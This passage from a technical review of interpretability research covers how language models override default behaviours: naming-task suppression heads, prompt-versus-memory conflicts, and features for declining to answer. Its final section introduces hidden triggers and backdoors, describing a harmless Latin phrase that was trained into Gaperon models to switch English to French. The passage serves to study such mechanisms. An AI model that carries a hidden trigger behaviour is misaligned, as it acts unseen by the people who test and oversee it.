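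Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search to locate these quantities. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so the method learns a rotation of the activation vector and swaps only some of the rotated coordinates. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs the causal model predicts.

They then divided the inputs into groups, each with its own causal model. They assigned inputs that no informative model fitted to a trivial model with no detail about how the network computes the answer. An explanation's strength is the share of inputs outside the trivial group, and its faithfulness is the share of interventions it predicts correctly. Using the trivial model for every input would give perfect faithfulness but zero strength.

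Combining models helped most when the required faithfulness was high. On a second task with 64 logical expressions, single models in one comparison covered at most half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, while its component models covered less than half. When the required faithfulness fell to 0.8, all single and combined models covered every input.

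A combined model could describe a network that follows one procedure for regular verbs and another for irregular ones. However, the method forms each group by choosing inputs on which the interventions succeed, so the groups need not match any condition that the network checks. The method also scores swaps within a group, but the decisive test of an override is a swap between groups, such as copying E from "walk" into "go". A good score within each group would therefore not show how the network selects a procedure.

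### Can any network be made to fit?

Distributed alignment search learns where the variables are, but a sufficiently flexible search might find them anywhere. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the learned map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it.

The proof relies on several assumptions. The main ones are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some setting of each layer can produce every possible output. A flexible map can then use what the layer retains about the input to work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose activations that produce that answer. The map does the work that the researcher attributes to the network. (The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network has enough layers and neurons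 to follow the algorithm's order of steps.)

Their experiments show that training can find such maps. On the same task of completing a sentence with the right name, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The accuracy of linear maps matched a 410-million-parameter model's ability much more closely, and was nearly perfect only once the model had finished training.

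With an unrestricted map, a researcher could therefore appear to find D, E and X, or even a rank variable, in a network that had only memorised each case. So how strongly a successful intervention supports an override depends on which maps the researcher allowed.

One reply is to require the map to generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorised details of the training examples. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare this to an old problem in the philosophy of mind, where loose definitions of computation implied that almost any physical system computes almost anything. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful guides to which maps to allow. In the past-tense network, a researcher could learn the location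 of E from one set of verbs and test it on another. A claim about rank would have to pass a harder test, in which intervening at a location learned from some pairs of rules reverses which rule wins in new pairs.

Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, its success in the trained network is only weak evidence about what training produced.

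A third reply is to allow only linear maps, on the view that networks store most information along directions in their activations. The proof then no longer applies, but this restriction may exclude information that a network stores non-linearly. Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that chooses "is" or "are" based on whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. A hypothetical neuron is added that records whether the subject is male or female but affects nothing else in the network. A learned direction halfway between this neuron and the direction for singular or plural can make it look as if the subject's gender determines the verb.

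Suppose the unused neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the value along the number direction is −0.5 for a singular subject, with values above zero producing "are". The sentence about the man is then at (−1, −0.5) and the one about the woman is at (1, −0.5). Copying the coordinate along the halfway direction from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 1 to both values, which moves the man's sentence to (0, 0.5). The network now writes "are" (author's calculation), although both subjects are singular and the network does not use their gender.

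Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in trained models on agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The same could happen with an override. If a default's answer is readable but unused, a learned direction could link it to another direction that controls the output, making the default look like an active competitor.

In the example, testing the two directions separately exposes the error, because changing only the gender neuron leaves the verb unchanged. This is harder in a trained network, where nobody knows the two directions in advance. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult even to define when the directions operate independently. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between a network and a causal model under matching interventions does not necessarily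 show which part of the network represents each variable.

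## How does a network learn to override a habit it acquired first?

Experiments on a finished network can show that one rule suppresses another, but not how the network came to work that way. Researchers can study this using checkpoints, copies of the network saved at intervals during training. One detailed study uses the naming task from the previous section, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Words that have appeared in a text tend to appear again, so repeating them is a useful habit for a language model. In this sentence the habit favours "John", which appears twice, so a model has to override it to answer "Mary".

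### The naming circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the finished GPT-2 Small completes such sentences. Over 100,000 examples, the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, and three groups do most of the work:

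- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the repeated subject) act at the end of the sentence. They read this record and steer the name movers away from "John".
- Name movers also act at the end. They attend to earlier names and copy whichever name they attend to into the output.

The override here works through attention. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' signal with one from a sentence containing three unrelated names, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". The name movers copy a name in either case, and the S-inhibition heads only change which name they copy.

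If this account is right, the model should struggle when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23%. When they inserted a third "John" instead, that share fell to 0.4%. The override therefore seems to depend on detecting repetition.

The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, but it is incomplete. With some combinations of heads removed, the circuit and the full model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task to study GPT-2 Small.

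### A head that suppresses copying

Two heads in the circuit lower the score of the correct name, even though the model does the task well. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one of them by studying it on ordinary web text. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

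In the naming task, the name movers already predict "Mary" when this head acts, so the head makes "Mary" less likely, but not by enough to change the answer. It responds to a word from the text that the model is about to repeat, whether or not repeating it would be correct.

The same behaviour can help in another model. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. Both names already have high scores when Pythia's copy-suppression heads act. The heads mainly lower the score of the name that appears more often, which is the wrong one.

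McDougall and colleagues did not know why copy-suppression heads form. One of their theories was that a network first learns to copy words naively, then learns to suppress copying to correct the resulting errors. They suggested using training checkpoints to compare when the two behaviours emerge.

### An early preference for the wrong name

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked performance on the naming task during the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of prompts on which the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one, so chance is 0.5.

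All three models started near chance, got worse and then became almost perfect. The lowest accuracy was 0.317 for the 160M model (at step 2,000 of 143,000), 0.293 for the 410M model and 0.363 for the 1B model. The 160M model's decline on this task was not visible in its loss on general text, which fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

The dip also appeared in nine other 160M runs, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the starting weights. All nine fell below chance, with an average low of 0.277. However, the models were not confidently answering "John" at this stage. In the main 160M run, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and the model's top choice was neither name on 98.7% of prompts.

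Dahiya and Blondin then replaced the activations at the second "John" with random values of the same overall size, in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model. At the low point, this raised the average logit difference (correct name minus repeated name) from −0.753 to +0.167. In the finished model, it lowered the difference from +3.790 to −0.336. They call this a reversal in causal role, because the information at the second mention first hurts the model's answer and later helps it.

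The reversal reveals little about the mechanism, though. Both interventions leave the logit difference close to zero, as expected if the model could no longer detect which name the sentence repeats. The sign of the change then depends mainly on which name had the higher logit beforehand. Individual heads provide better evidence.

### What pushes towards the repeated name

To find the heads responsible for the early preference, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output separately at the low point. They selected the heads whose replacement raised the correct name's probability and its lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated one. These were 21 of 144 heads in the 160M model, 17 of 384 in the 410M model and 22 of 128 in the 1B model.

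They then tested each set on prompts with new names and sentence templates, replacing each head's output at the end of the sentence with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. Averaging over many names avoids inserting a specific name that would compete with "John". The logit difference rose by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. The correct name's lead over both other names also rose, but in the 1B model the increase could have been due to chance.

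Dahiya and Blondin had chosen heads whose replacement helped, so some improvement was likely. They therefore built 200 comparison sets for the 160M model from heads in the same layers with similar attention and outputs. Replacing a comparison set raised the logit difference by at most 0.056, while replacing the chosen set on the same prompts raised it by 1.092.

A further test shows that these heads copy names. Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information the heads read from the first "John" with information from another name. In the 160M model, the logit for "John" fell by 2.025 and the other name's logit rose by 2.257.

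The models seem to have learned to repeat names in general, which favors "John" because that name appears twice, rather than a specific rule of choosing whichever name appears twice. Such a rule should make two mentions raise a name's logit by more than the sum of their separate effects, but in every model they raised it by less.

Dahiya and Blondin also found a direction in the activations that showed whether a name had appeared before. Removing it from the 160M model at the low point reduced accuracy further, to as little as 0.230, so this direction was not the cause of the wrong preference.

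### The suppressing head develops later

In each finished model, Dahiya and Blondin identified the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name, then traced it back through the checkpoints. In the 160M model, this head is in layer 8. The last column below shows how far the head's output points towards raising the logit for "John". A negative value means the output lowers that logit.

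| Training step | Attention from the end of the sentence to the second "John" | Output in the "John" direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end of training) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head was almost inactive when the model was most often wrong and became active as accuracy recovered. This timing alone does not show that the head caused the recovery, because many other parts of the model changed between the same checkpoints.

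Dahiya and Blondin tested the cause by copying the head's weights from the finished model into the model at its low point. They left everything else unchanged, so the copied head operated on the early model's activations.

| Model | Logit difference at the low point | With the transplanted head | At the end of training | Share of the gap closed | Accuracy with the transplanted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
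| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | 0.687 |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 0.893 |
| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 0.810 |

One head was therefore enough to reverse the preference on most prompts. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed at most 10.7% of the gap, so mature weights don't help in general. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 raised the 160M model's accuracy only from 0.317 to 0.363, so the head had to learn a new computation, not just produce a stronger output. But the early model must already have carried much of the information the mature head uses, or the transplant would have failed.

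It's less clear how the head suppresses "John". Its output directly lowers the name's logit, which would make it a negative vote. But it attends from the end of the sentence to the second "John", as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 Small, so it may also steer later heads away from the name.

### Does the habit survive?

These results suggest that the network learned to suppress the habit while leaving it in place. The transplant reversed the preference without changing the copying heads, so this arrangement can work. It is doubtful whether training left the habit equally intact.

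Removing one suppressing head from the finished model usually doesn't bring "John" back, though it should if that head alone were holding back an intact habit. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output with its average, the 160M model's logit difference fell from 3.790 to 1.131, but the model still preferred the correct name on 78% of prompts. The larger models did so on 90% and 99%.

Other components must therefore support the correct answer. Some are probably also suppressors, since a separate search found 14 heads with a suppressing effect in the finished 160M model. Others raise the score of the correct name. In the 410M model, transplanting eight such heads along with the main suppressor closed 88.1% of the gap, compared with 67.9% for the main suppressor alone.

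The copying heads changed too. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the same sets of heads at later checkpoints, the benefit was much smaller and no longer consistent. In the 160M model, the set that had harmed the answer at the low point eventually helped.

Tigges and colleagues also found that one of its 21 heads, in layer 4, began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens (close to step 2,000) and stopped at about 30 billion. A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, so it would favour the wrong answer until something directed its attention to "Mary". This could explain how copying heads became useful without losing the ability to copy, but it is a conjecture.

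The evidence best supports the view that suppression developed after copying and did much to overturn the early preference, while the role of the copying heads also changed. These changes don't require the network to represent an explicit ordering of rules. The experiments link the suppressing head to repeated names but provide no evidence that it represents a rank that could apply to other rules.

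### Three symbols

Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the training data alone could produce this sequence by training small transformers on a task with two rules. Each input has three symbols. If all three differ, the network should output the last one, so "x y z" gives "z". If the third symbol repeats the first, it should output the middle one, so "a b a" gives "b". The first rule covered 90%, 95% or 98% of the examples, depending on the run.

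All ten runs fell below chance on the repeated-symbol examples before learning them. The drop is small in absolute terms because chance is only 2% with 50 possible symbols or 1% with 100, and a network that always copies the last symbol scores zero. But it shows that the networks learned the common rule first and used it where the exception should have applied.

In nine runs, the causal role of the third symbol also reversed during training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced this symbol with a different one and measured the logit for "b" minus the logit for "a". The replacement raised this difference early in training and lowered it later.

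Any network that learned copying before the exception should behave this way. While it only copies, changing "a b a" to "a b c" removes what leads it to output "a". Once it knows the exception, the same change removes what leads it to output "b". Both a network with a suppressing head and one with a gate that selects between two separate procedures would show the reversal. Dahiya and Blondin therefore present the task as evidence that this mixture of examples is enough to produce the dip and the reversal, and leave open how the trained networks work internally.

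Copying is also more common here than the exception, and simpler, since it needs only the last symbol while the exception requires comparing two positions. Training on data where the exception is more common would help show which property makes the networks learn copying first.

### How often the exception appears

Dahiya and Blondin varied how often the exception appeared in a more realistic setting. They trained eight-layer language models on Wikipedia text, with a fixed share of the training sequences replaced by naming sentences. They then tested the models on names that appeared in those sentences and on names that did not.

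| Share of naming sentences | Lowest accuracy before recovery, new names | Final accuracy, new names | Final accuracy, familiar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No recovery | 0.283 | 0.217 |
| 5% | 0.457 | 0.903 | 1.000 |
| 15% | 0.467 | 0.910 | 1.000 |
| 30% | No dip observed | 0.757 | 1.000 |

At 5% and 15%, the dip and recovery appeared with all three random seeds. At 30%, the models were already above chance at the first test after training began. A model can apparently learn the exception without a long period of preferring the wrong name, although a brief dip could have occurred before that test. The 30% model also did worse on new names despite its perfect score on familiar ones, so it may have learned something narrower than the general rule.

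The models trained without added sentences kept preferring the repeated name, which suggests that ordinary text is enough to teach the habit. But they had seen only about 330 million tokens by the end of training, while Pythia 160M had seen about 4.2 billion at its low point (author's calculation). Their failure to recover is therefore weak evidence that the exception needs special training data, and Pythia learned it from a general text collection.

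### Where the pattern recurs and where it fails

Dahiya and Blondin found the same order in two separately trained GPT-2 models, although the suppressing head differed between them. Early in training, replacing the output of the head that would later do the suppressing had almost no effect, while disrupting an early signal about the repeated name improved the answer.

A task about capitals gave similar results. The prompt states the capitals of two countries, and the model must then repeat the first one, so the capital mentioned more recently competes with the right answer. Accuracy fell from 0.567 to 0.083 and later rose to 0.917. The head that suppressed the competing capital at the end of training had almost no effect while accuracy was low.

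Subject-verb agreement did not fit the pattern. In a phrase such as "the keys near the cabinet", the verb should agree with "keys", but the nearer noun, "cabinet", could lead the network to favour a singular verb. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activation at the nearer noun with one from a matched prompt. This slightly improved agreement throughout training, with an effect of 0.020 at step 256 and 0.022 at the end, and the effect never changed sign.

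The structure of the task may explain this. The second "John" pushes a copying model towards the wrong name, but a more capable model can use it to identify which name to exclude. "Cabinet" gives no information about whether the subject is singular or plural, so learning to rely on it wouldn't help a model. A network could learn to override the nearer noun without showing any reversal on this test. The result is evidence against treating the reversal as a general sign of learned overrides, but it doesn't show that agreement involves no override.

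### Why copying comes first

Dahiya and Blondin leave open why the Pythia models learn to copy names before they learn to suppress them. Suppression may depend on copying. A head that lowers the score of a repeated name does little to reduce the loss until other heads have raised that score, so training would do little to develop it earlier. McDougall and colleagues proposed a similar theory.

The order could instead come from the training data, for example because repeating a word is the right prediction more often than avoiding one. The results at different frequencies fit this explanation, but they don't exclude the first, since both could be true. Dahiya and Blondin suggest changing the data or intervening during training to alter how copying develops. If suppression depends on copying, delaying the copying heads should delay the suppressing head too.

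## What decides between a remembered fact, the prompt and declining to answer?

Copy-suppression heads also matter when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. Copying from the prompt and recalling the fact give different answers, so suppressing copying can change which one the model outputs. A chat model asked for a fact can also decline to answer. The choice between prompt and memory seems to depend mostly on which signal is stronger, while the choice between answering and declining looks more like a gate.

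### A false statement in the prompt

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The copied answer is "Google" and the remembered answer is "Apple". Across 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small ranked the copied answer above the remembered one 96% of the time.

They used the logit lens to follow the remembered answer, "Apple", and the copied answer, "Google", through the layers. At the end of the prompt, both logits rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 in the last one, and "Google" pulled ahead only after the fifth layer. A gate that switched off recall would probably have kept the logit for "Apple" low. The rise in the "Apple" logit is only weak evidence against such a gate, however, because related words tend to get similar logits, so a rising logit for "Google" may also raise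 the one for "Apple".

A few late attention heads accounted for most of the difference. Four strongly favoured the copied answer. Two others, in layers 10 and 11, supplied about 70% of the heads' total support for the remembered answer. These two also attended mainly to "Google", but they lowered its logit by about 1.1 each, more than any other head did, and did not raise the logit for "Apple". One of them is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied on web text.

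When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of remembered answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. They also multiplied the two heads' attention to "Google" by five, leaving the heads' other attention weights unchanged. Each head then subtracted roughly five times as much from the logit for "Google", and the share of remembered answers rose to about 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

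### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

These results could mean that the heads suppress statements that conflict with the model's memory, or that they suppress any word the model is about to copy. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by making the statement in the prompt true, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make "Apple" less likely here if they suppress copying, but not if they suppress only false statements.

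Multiplying the heads' attention made the correct answer less likely. GPT-2 gave it on fewer than 90% of prompts with a multiplier of five, and on fewer than 70% with a multiplier of ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". On the original prompts, the same changes to random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 mostly left the copied answer in place, which is evidence against the idea that such large multipliers could cause the effect whichever heads they act on. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general, which makes the true answer more likely only when the prompt is false.

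In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found further evidence for this when they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They kept only prompts on which GPT-2 gave one of the two answers before any intervention. The last column is the author's calculation.

| Second part of the prompt | Attention of the two heads to the false answer | Remembered answers | Copied answers | Neither |
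|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Unchanged | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Multiplied by 5 | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Multiplied by 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

With questions, the intervention removed almost 2,000 copied answers but added only about 600 remembered ones. Most of the rest became a word that was neither the copied nor the remembered answer. Lowering the score of "Google" makes the model answer "Apple" only if "Apple" has the next highest score, and these heads do nothing to ensure that.

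GPT-2 could often copy the "remembered" answer from the prompt too. In 62.3% of its prompts, the subject's name contains the correct answer, as "Nintendo DS Lite" contains "Nintendo". When Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention by ten, GPT-2 gave the correct answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On many prompts, the model may therefore have been choosing between two words to copy, without needing memory. Pythia-6.9B depended less on the subject's name containing the answer. On prompts where it didn't, strengthening the heads raised correct answers from about 30% to about 40%.

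The original prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model completes correctly when the prompt contains no false statement, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia. So in almost half of the GPT-2 cases, the prompt had no clearly preferred memory to override. The main results for both models held when they filtered the prompts properly.

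### How much the wording matters

The table above also shows that changing the wording can affect the answer as much as changing the heads. Phrasing the prompt as a question raised the share of remembered answers from 5% to almost 50% without any intervention. The original prompts favored copying because they repeated the start of a sentence word for word, which makes a language model much more likely to finish it the same way.

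Smaller changes in wording also had an effect. GPT-2 gave the remembered answer on 1.9% of prompts when "Review" replaced "Redefine", and on 6.4% when "Assess" did. Strengthening the two heads raised these rates to 31% and 49%, widening the gap. Campregher and colleagues varied the sentence patterns and counted between 10 and 2,186 remembered answers in 10,000. The count was lowest when both sentences began "Many people know".

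The question's topic also affects which answer the model gives. When Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the two GPT-2 heads, remembered answers became more common than copied ones in only three categories, which covered vehicles, computers and the internet. Questions about vehicles and computers made up over half of the original data, and most of them asked which company makes a product whose name begins with the company's name.

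In Pythia-6.9B, one late attention head promotes the answer copied from the prompt when the answer is a place, and the remembered answer when it is a language. Its effect averages close to zero over all prompts, so a search for the most influential heads would overlook it. Because its effect depends on what the fact is about, a head like this does not represent a general rule that memory outranks the prompt, or the reverse.

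### Making the prompt win

Models can also make the opposite error and rely on memory when they should use a document. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this error in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They gave each model passages with the true answer replaced by another, and kept only the questions on which the model still gave its remembered answer. Because of this selection, the models answered from the passage on less than 3% of the questions without steering.

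To change this, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features are interpretable, and each has a direction that researchers can use for steering. Earlier methods steered with every feature whose activity correlated strongly enough with following the passage, which could be more than 50 in one layer. Zhang and colleagues found that some single features worked better than the whole set.

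One method increases the activation of each candidate feature separately and records which other features become more active. It favours features that many others activate, then steers with those in the most effective layer and the layers before it. In Gemma this left only eight features, and steering with them made the model answer from the passage on 79.3% of questions in one dataset and 75.8% in another. The best earlier method reached 69.5% and 43.0%. The gains in the two Llama models were only about 2 to 8 percentage points.

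With the chosen features, accuracy also stayed at 95% or higher on questions without a conflict, which the models had already answered almost perfectly. The best earlier method reduced it to as little as 77%.

In Gemma, the strong features that Zhang and colleagues examined made most heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the passage. Steering with these features therefore strengthened the prompt's influence on the answer, while the GPT-2 heads weaken it. A feature that makes the model answer from the passage on many different questions comes closer to an explicit ordering of the two rules than those heads do. But a general boost to attention on the passage would have the same effect, and it would strengthen one rule without representing its rank against the other.

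### Two facts from training

A model can also learn contradictory facts from its training text, so that both answers come from memory. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts with invented people. They wrote two biographies for each of 1,000 people, differing only in the person's university or employer, and one biography for each of another 1,000. They then continued training four language models on these texts, and trained a comparison version of each model without the second biography in each pair.

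They then prompted the models with phrases such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" and used the logit lens to measure how uncertain the prediction was at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell at the same pace in both versions until layer 40. After that it kept falling in the comparison version but rose in the version with conflicting biographies. The other three models showed the same pattern. The competing facts thus affect the prediction mainly in the last layers, although the logit lens could miss earlier signs of the conflict.

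To find which components mattered, Pham and colleagues copied activations from the comparison version into the conflicted one and counted how often this changed the answer from the second biography's fact to the first's. They repeated the test with real facts, after training the models on both the original passage and an altered one. In each cell, the first percentage is for invented people and the second for real facts.

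| Model | Best single attention layer | 30 heads chosen for each conflict | Heads that matter in at least half of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 / 14.1 | 68.1 / 47.8 | 4.7 / 2.8 (5 heads) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9 / 42.5 | 80.5 / 52.6 | 46.9 / 29.3 (27 heads) |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5 / 30.3 | 97.8 / 61.1 | 33.1 / 16.1 (14 heads) |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 / 27.4 | 92.1 / 35.4 | 51.5 / 14.2 (24 heads) |

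The heads in the last column were not enough to reverse most of the conflicts, which suggests that no single mechanism settles them all. Even in Llama-3.2-1B, 27 shared heads changed far fewer answers than 30 heads chosen for the particular conflict. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two facts and the stronger signal determines the answer. That would be weighted competition, with no representation of which fact outranks the other. They acknowledge that their search was coarse and could have missed a shared circuit.

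Many heads supported both facts. In OPT-2.7B, silencing the 30 heads that most supported the winning fact changed the answer in 48% of the conflicts about invented people. Silencing only those that did not also support the other fact changed it in 99%. Such specialised heads were rarer for real facts, which may be why those conflicts were harder to reverse.

The most reliable intervention was amplifying the heads that supported the losing fact. This changed the answer in 84% to 99% of conflicts about invented people and 48% to 78% of conflicts about real facts. But these heads were selected because they supported that fact, so amplifying them could produce it even if something else normally settles the conflict. The result shows that the model could still retrieve the losing fact, but it is weaker evidence about how that fact lost.

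### Declining to answer as a default

When a model has no relevant fact to recall, it can guess or decline. Training on ordinary text encourages guessing, because a sentence about someone's sport usually goes on to name a sport. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asks it in a conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of such a person.

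In 2025, researchers traced this behaviour with attribution graphs, which show how features in a model raise or lower one another on a particular prompt. One group of features promotes declining to answer. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so the model declines by default in such conversations. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further. In the question about Batkin, other features still pushed the model towards naming a sport, but the features for declining had a larger effect.

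Michael Jordan's name instead activates features for known entities and known answers. These inhibit the features for declining, which are then inactive or weaker than in the question about Batkin, and the model answers "Basketball". In the terms used earlier, recognising the name is an exception that gates off the default of declining.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, and sometimes chess. A gate would produce this result, because switching off the refusal allows an answer but doesn't supply a fact. When the researchers inhibited the known-answer features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

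Unexpectedly, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The known-answer features may still have been inhibiting the refusal, which would be consistent with a gate. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

The gate can also open when the model cannot answer correctly. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known entities and known answers were active, though less so than for Jordan, and substantially inhibiting them made the model decline. The model had apparently learned the name but not the fact in question, so activity in these features is only a rough sign that it can answer.

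### Known and unknown names in Gemma

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found related features in Gemma 2, using names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the names in between.

For each sparse-autoencoder feature, they subtracted how often it was active on unknown names from how often it was active on known ones. A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They scored each feature separately on four kinds of name and chose the features whose lowest score was highest, which excluded features specific to one kind, such as films. The resulting features distinguish "12 Angry Men" from "20 Angry Men"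 and "Michael Jordan" from "Michael Joordan". The best ones were in the middle layers.

They tested these features on 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined some of them. Adding the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of them, for every kind of name. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. When they changed the model's weights so that no component could write in this feature's direction, the model declined far less often.

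Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a fictitious basketball player whom the unmodified model had declined to discuss. In these experiments, Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as large as the residual stream, so the results are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally contribute.

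The unknown-name feature can weaken recall as well as promote a refusal. It makes certain attention heads attend less to the name, and those heads normally carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt.

In Gemma, the unknown-name feature had the stronger effect, as one would expect if the model normally answers and unfamiliar names trigger refusal, so this evidence doesn't establish that declining is the default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for declining are generally active in conversations, and the features for known answers were the ones that reliably changed the outcome. The two models may have learned the same behaviour in different ways.

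Ferrando and colleagues found the Gemma features in the base model, which had no chat training, but steering with them changed refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have connected existing features for known and unknown names to the new behaviour of declining to answer.

### A contest and a gate

Interventions affect the two overrides differently. When the prompt conflicts with memory, weakening the copied answer helps the next strongest candidate, and the outcome shifts gradually as researchers multiply the heads' attention by larger amounts. When the model chooses between answering and declining, activating a feature for known names acts on the features for declining before they affect the output, so the model answers even if it has nothing to recall.

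The distinction is not perfectly clean, because the gate in Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes closes only partly, and the remaining tendency to decline still competes with the possible answers at the output. Features for known names are more general than the heads in GPT-2, since they respond to people, films, cities and songs. But they concern only one override, and the experiments provide no evidence that they could reverse the outcome of a conflict between other rules, as an explicit ordering would.

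Both accounts are less certain in other models. Copied and remembered answers also compete in Llama 3.1 8B, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that its heads were much less specialised. One head clearly promoted copying, while support for the remembered answer was spread over many heads. Disabling the copying head or strengthening the two heads that most supported the remembered answer only raised the share of remembered answers from 15% to 22%. About half of the final logits appeared only in the last layer, so the logit lens may have missed important heads in earlier layers.

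The features for known and unknown names had similar effects in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the effects were weaker in the two larger models. The clearest evidence for a gate comes from detailed study of only a few prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published.

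## How are behaviours behind a hidden trigger carried and found?

In the conflicts described so far, researchers knew when each rule applied, so they could write inputs that set one rule against another. They lack this knowledge when a behaviour depends on a hidden trigger. A trigger is an input feature that switches on an otherwise absent behaviour, such as a rare phrase that makes a model change language. It is the condition for an exception that almost never applies, so a model can pass thousands of ordinary tests without showing the behaviour. Researchers call a trigger and its behaviour a backdoor if someone put them into the model through training.

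The internal mechanism is easiest to study when the trigger is public and harmless, because researchers can then compare prompts with and without it.

### A Latin phrase that switches English to French

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers included two harmless triggers in the training text, each made of three Latin words. One makes the model continue English text in French, and the other in German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger works 98.9% of the time.

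Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through that model's 32 layers. They ran the model on English prompts ending with the phrase, then ran it again with noise in place of the phrase's nine tokens. They copied activations from the first run into the second, one component at a time, and measured the average logit difference between a set of French tokens and a set of English ones. Each component's score is the share of the difference lost to the noise that is recovered by restoring that component's activations.

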